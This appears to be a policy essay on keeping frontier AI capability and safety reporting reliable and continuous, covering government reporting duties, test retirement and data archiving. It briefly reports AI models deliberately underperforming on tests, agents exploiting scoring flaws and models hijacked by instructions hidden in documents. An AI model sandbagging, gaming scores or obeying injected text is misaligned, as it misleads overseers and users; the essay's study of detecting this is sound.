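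Pairing figures makes them harder to manipulate. If a company looked less carefully for incidents, its incident rate would fall, but so would its monitor's catch rate on staged cases. If it moved compute to a supplier, its reported compute would fall but its model's score would not. This would look like a sudden gain in efficiency and might prompt an inspection. Deliberate underperformance on tests is harder to detect, though a model that scores 61% on the common set and clearly outperforms its rivals on customers' work should be examined further.

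Companies also have less reason to distort a figure if its only consequence is another test. A government that wants both early warning and binding limits could therefore use the reported figures to decide what to investigate, and base the limits on tests that outsiders run.

### Developers that don't report

Some developers will never file a form because they are outside the government's jurisdiction or below its thresholds, but outsiders can still fill in part of it for them. On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which gathers 17 evaluations of AI models, including Chinese and open-weight ones. One measures how often agents exploit a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë* reports rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini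 3.8 Flash. Another measures how often malicious instructions hidden in a document take over a model. Two other Google models, from the Gemini 4 family, had the lowest rates on that test, at 2.3% and 2.5%, compared with 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for one of Nvidia's models. A company's ranking therefore depends heavily on which danger is tested and which of its models the tester picks.

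Gray Swan says it pays for the evaluations it publishes and keeps editorial control. It is also developing 12 new safety tests with Nvidia, whose models it ranks, so it would help if someone else could repeat the results.

The method of Ho and colleagues estimates general capability from test scores alone. It makes no assumption about how much compute a developer used, which is useful when the developer won't say. Epoch AI's public dataset, described in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, already lists each model's score, range of error, country and accessibility. Outsiders can measure more with open-weight models, because anyone can download them and run the shared tests. If the developer has also published the pretrained version, outsiders can calculate its loss in bits per byte.

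Outsiders can't test models that a company keeps internal, so analysts have to estimate their capabilities. Suppose a foreign developer's best public model scores 160 on an index that rises by 14 points a year. If the developer typically uses models internally for two months before release, its best internal model probably scores about 162. If it typically waits six months, the estimate rises to about 167. The developer's form should show the whole range and the assumption behind it.

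Such an estimate assumes that the developer keeps to the trend. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese companies about 6 to 7 months behind American ones, but 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. The gap could therefore change when American companies hold back releases, even if nothing changed in Chinese laboratories. A Chinese company could also make a discovery that wouldn't affect any public score until it released the resulting model. IFP wants US intelligence agencies to build a joint unit on Chinese technology to watch for this, with analysts who warn of imminent dangers.

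The fields for research automation, near misses and forecasts would mostly stay blank for these developers. Analysts shouldn't fill the gaps with an industry average, because a company that refuses to report may be hiding unusually bad figures. When deciding which domestic companies to inspect, a government could assume that each missing figure is at the upper end of its plausible range. A developer whose true figures were lower would then have a reason to file.

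## Keeping the data available over time

A well-designed report is of little use as a warning if it stops after two years. Analysts need past figures to judge whether a new one is unusual, so a break costs more than the missing quarters. Suppose an index rises by 8 points a year and each quarterly reading has an error of 1.5 points. If analysts fit a straight line to *n* readings, the standard error of the estimated pace, in points a year, is

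4 × 1.5 ÷ √(n(n² − 1) ÷ 12).

The 95% margin of error on the pace is about 1 point a year either way with 12 readings, or three years of data, but about 5 points with four readings. If a government scrapped the index and started an unrelated one, analysts with four new readings could say only that the pace was between 3 and 13 points a year, and they could easily miss an acceleration in that time.

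Gaps in the data also tend to come when the data are most needed, because a company has more reason to skip a report when its figures are embarrassing, and a government has more reason to classify figures that are alarming.

### The American duty that ended in 2025

The United States lost one series of reports before it had properly begun. President Biden's 2023 AI order, Executive Order 14110, told the Commerce Department to require ongoing reports from companies developing the most powerful general models. The companies were to describe their current and planned training, their security, who held the models' weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. Owners of very large computing clusters were to report their location and total computing power.

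The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent companies a compulsory survey in January 2024. In September it proposed a rule that would make the reports quarterly (Federal Register, 2024). A company would notify the bureau if it was training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or planned to within six months. The bureau would then send questions, which the company would have to answer within 30 days. The bureau estimated that no more than 15 companies were above its thresholds and that the reports would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total, roughly the work of two or three full-time staff.

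The draft would require a company that had reported once to write in for the next seven quarters, even if it had nothing to report. This requirement is worth copying because it would let the bureau distinguish a company that had stopped training large models from one that had stopped responding.

The rule never took effect. The AI policy database AGORA lists it as not finalised in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). President Trump revoked the order behind it on 20 January 2025, as the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) records. If companies had started filing in April 2025, they would have sent seven reports by October 2026, covering the months in which Anthropic's pace roughly doubled. The draft didn't require a capability index, so these reports might not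 have shown the acceleration, but the bureau could have added questions about it.

The duty rested on the Defense Production Act, which allowed the president to collect such information but didn't require it, so a president could end the duty alone.

### Tests that a government stops publishing

A government can also keep collecting results but stop publishing them. In June 2026, Trump administration officials told CAISI, the federal testing centre, to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the new executive order on AI and security. The Wall Street Journal reported this from unnamed sources, in an article that Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued to test models internally. Officials had also made it take down its May announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.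 The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* notes that the department gave no explanation.

The halt was only partial, and some comparable data still reached the public. CAISI later assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. In July, CAISI and Britain's AISI published hacking results for Kimi K3, another Chinese model, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The assessment includes a chart comparing Kimi K3 with other models on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a complete attack.

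In August, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wrote to the commerce secretary about reports that CAISI no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Khanna (2026) also pointed out that the centre had lost two leaders since April. When an evaluator stops publishing only some of its results, it is hard for outsiders to tell why. A missing assessment could mean that nobody ran the test, that the result was dull, or that it was too alarming to publish.

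CAISI had support from both parties and from industry. OpenAI had spoken to officials about preserving CAISI's power, and Republican Senator Ted Budd asked for publication to resume, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). This support did not protect CAISI's publications, because officials could order them stopped.

It is reasonable to keep some hacking results secret, since details could help attackers and published questions can leak into training data. But secrecy also excludes people who might notice a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the June order for letting the National Security Agency both set the classified standard and decide which models meet it. The paper proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory,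 as outside assessors, because they have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money. These centres could also keep a second copy of the results, which would help if a later administration lost interest.

A partner can publish some of the work instead. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that in October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it had developed with the centre, and tested about 30 models on it. By then the centre had its third name since the Biden administration.

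### Reports that companies choose not to make

In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published the results of its safety tests, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Both companies had promised the Biden White House that they would report on all significant new models. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* mentions the defence that the promise set no deadline, but for weeks outsiders couldn't tell whether Google had tested the model at all. A late report leaves less time to act on any warning it contains, and a missing one leaves a gap in the company's data over time. Such promises need a deadline and a definition of "significant" so that outsiders can tell when a company has broken them.

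Companies can also change what their reports measure. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes how Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. The old policy had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The new one has a single, higher threshold for automated research, at which a model could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. A model could pass the old threshold and remain below the new one, so a report that a model was "below our threshold" meant something different in March than in January.

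The same revision dropped Anthropic's implied promise to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable, but introduced risk reports every three to six months, which cover internal models that add significant risk. Anthropic argued that the old policy had discouraged it from admitting that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards. That is plausible, and it suggests that a weaker commitment can sometimes produce better data. Williams and Freund came to view the change more favourably because of its transparency, though they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitment without the reports. Anthropic could have continued the old series by judging its models against both the old and new thresholds for a year.

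A wider review in July 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier safety commitments (WBUR, *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds*, 2026).

For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score AI companies on 100 questions about what they make public. The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). This third edition was still the latest in October 2026, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). In that edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Compute was among the subjects on which companies scored lower, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing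 the safeguards around it* (2026).

The fall from 58 to 40 is hard to interpret because the index itself changed. For 2025 the researchers added questions, made several stricter and scored four companies for the first time, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The newcomers can't account for the whole fall. Thirteen companies averaging 40 have 520 points in total. Without xAI and Midjourney, which scored 14 each, the other 11 average about 45. Even if the other two newcomers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, had also scored 14, the nine established companies would average about 52, still below 58. The rest of the fall could come from stricter questions, companies leaving the index or companies disclosing less. Scoring the same companies on both sets of questions for one year would have separated these causes.

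### When a developer sells shares

US securities law restricts what a company can say publicly around a share offering, so that investors rely on the prospectus. This quiet period customarily lasts until 25 days after trading begins. A company that publishes an impressive capability score during this period risks being accused of promoting its shares.

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, the Associated Press reported, so by that custom its quiet period would run until 14 December. It still published its loss curve and its training-compute disclosure on 4 December. The quiet period therefore held back less than Mowshowitz had feared, although outsiders can't know what the company's lawyers removed or postponed.

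A company can more easily keep reporting while it prepares to sell shares if it was already reporting before it decided to sell them. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 169, a company that isn't yet public can keep releasing the kind of factual business information it has regularly released before, provided the information isn't aimed at investors. The rule doesn't cover forecasts. If Alder had published its test scores every quarter for two years, it would have a good argument for publishing the next ones on time. Its forecast for the next model would be safer in a confidential filing to the government.

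The pressure continues after the quiet period. Shareholders of a listed company can sue over misleading statements, so its lawyers may prefer to publish fewer numbers. The same liability makes its securities filings more believable, as with Anthropic's training delay. But a company writes these filings for investors, who don't need to compare its incident rate with a rival's.

A legal duty to report on fixed dates would reduce the problem, because the company could no longer time its reports to look good. But it would also give officials inside information if they learned of a jump in a listed company's scores before the market did, so the data office would need strict rules against trading on it.

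### A test that wore out

Some data series have to end because the test no longer works. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, was a standard measure of coding ability from 2024. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI, which had created this version of the test, announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores.

OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), often because the automatic check required a detail that the problem description never mentioned. One check required a particular function name, so a correct solution that used another name failed. The share of faulty problems would be lower across the whole test, since OpenAI had picked problems that were hard for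 models. But if none of the 82 were solvable, a model that hadn't seen the answers could score at most about 84% on the test.

Some models had already seen the answers to the problems they were tested on. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them showed that it remembered the software's release notes. OpenAI also tested models from Anthropic and Google, and found that all of them could reproduce parts of some problems or solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's ID.

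The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Models were running out of sound problems to solve, which a government relying on this test might have mistaken for a slowdown in coding progress. OpenAI was right to retire the test and gave its evidence, unlike companies that quietly drop a test. But OpenAI also competes on these scores, so an agency should decide when to retire tests used in a common report.

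### Joining the old test to the new one

When an agency replaces a test, it can preserve the series by running the same models on the old and new tests. The example below uses invented scores and converts each one to the logistic scale from earlier, ln(score ÷ (1 − score)).

| Model | Old test | New test | Difference on the logistic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 1.79 |
| B | 88% | 55% | 1.79 |
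| C | 93% | 69% | 1.79 |

The new test is harder by about 1.79 for all three models, so analysts can convert scores in both directions. An older model that scored 50% on the old test would have scored about 14% on the new one. A later model that scores 85% on the new test would have scored about 97% on the old one, only 4 points ahead of Model C. The agency needed a harder test because the old one would have shown such a small gap.

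In real data the differences vary. If a company trained its model on the old test's answers, the model's score will fall further than the others' on a clean test, and including it will distort the conversion. Each conversion also adds error. Suppose the agency replaces its test four times and links each old test to its replacement using a single model, with an error of 0.2 each time. The combined error is 0.2 × √4 = 0.4, about the difference between scores of 50% and 60%. Using three models for each link would reduce it to about 0.23, the difference between roughly 50% and 56%.

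Like Epoch AI's index, this method works only if some models can be run on both tests. Often only the newest models are still available, and they are poorly suited because they score near the maximum on the old test. True scores of 97% and 99% differ by 1.1 on the logistic scale, so a small error in the old score makes the conversion very uncertain. The best models for linking the two tests have middling scores on both, but companies are likely to withdraw these first. METR had this problem when it revised its task set in January 2026. An agency should therefore introduce the new test while good models still score well below 90% on the old one.

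Epoch AI shows how to document such a change. In February 2026 it upgraded the tools and computing limits it uses for SWE-bench Verified, and models' scores rose significantly. The version log in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records the date, whether each update should affect scores, and that Epoch AI retested key models. The default graph leaves out results from before the upgrade, so readers don't attribute gains from the upgrade to better models.

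### What to archive

Storing old models is cheap. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running it years later is harder, because it may need old software, the original tools and suitable chips. The archive should therefore keep all the original test settings and run the model occasionally to check that it still works.

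Developers could hold these archives themselves and let a testing body use them on request. That would avoid another copy of the weights that spies could steal, but the testing body could lose access if a company failed or changed its mind. Including one or two open-weight models among the reference models would provide a backup, since nobody can withdraw them.

Raw results are almost as useful as the models and much easier to share. Suppose Alder's 2024 model solved 250 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, including 2 of the 82 faulty ones, and its 2026 model solved 400, including 10. If Alder had kept the result for every problem, analysts could drop the faulty ones and recalculate the scores without rerunning either model. The scores would change from 50% and 80% to 59% and 93%. Analysts couldn't make this correction from the totals alone. If Alder also kept the models' full answers,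 analysts could regrade them, though no archive can remove the effect of having trained on the test.

### Making the duty last

A statute is the best protection against a change of president, because Congress has to pass another law to repeal it. But a statute doesn't guarantee money or effort, and without a budget, agencies could end up collecting reports that nobody analyses. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the June 2026 order relies on existing budgets, which leaves unclear how agencies will pay for the new work.

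An agency that can update its definitions, as was intended for the thresholds in the 2024 draft rule, could also use that power to end a data series quietly. Raising the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ FLOP, for example, might excuse every company from reporting without repealing anything. To prevent this, the law could require the agency to collect figures under both the old and new definitions for a year and publish its reasons for the change.

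Fixed review dates would require the agency to check for measures that are no longer useful. If a review ended without a decision, the old definitions should stay in force. An expiry date would end the data series whenever legislators were too busy to renew it or couldn't agree.

Sending the same report to offices in several countries protects it from any one government. CAISI and AISI have already tested Kimi K3 together, and AISI could have published its own results if CAISI had withdrawn. However, a US government that wanted secrecy could pressure companies not to share abroad, and every recipient adds a risk of leaks. The Congressional Research Service raises a similar concern about gathering sensitive model details in federal systems. The more sensitive fields, such as planned training runs, should therefore go to fewer countries.

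Independent trackers provide another backup, but many depend on grants that last only a few years. A government could fund them for five or ten years at a time, or charge large developers a fee and distribute the money itself so that no company could threaten to withdraw it. In return, trackers should deposit their data and methods with a library or university so that someone else could continue the series if a tracker closed.

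### The danger of collecting yesterday's figures

A reporting regime that is hard to abolish may also be hard to improve. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security said that its threshold of 10²⁶ operations was higher than the training compute of all or virtually all models in use. Two years later, Anthropic was training models below that threshold that advanced the frontier. If a law had fixed the threshold at that number, it would have covered almost no models at first and later missed many of the important ones. Similarly, if a law had required scores on SWE-bench Verified, companies would still have to spend time reporting them even though memorization now inflates them, and officials might be reassured by a test that could no longer show an improvement.

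This is a strong argument against writing particular tests and thresholds into a statute, but a much weaker one against fixing who must report, to whom and on which dates, since those choices don't become outdated when models improve. The 2024 draft already worked partly this way, with a fixed calendar and a list of topics to which the bureau could add questions.

Overlap also makes more work for developers, who have to run two sets of tests for a time. When an agency can't wait, for example because somebody has leaked all the questions, it should drop the test at once and mark a break in the series, so that nobody mistakes the change of test for a change in the models.
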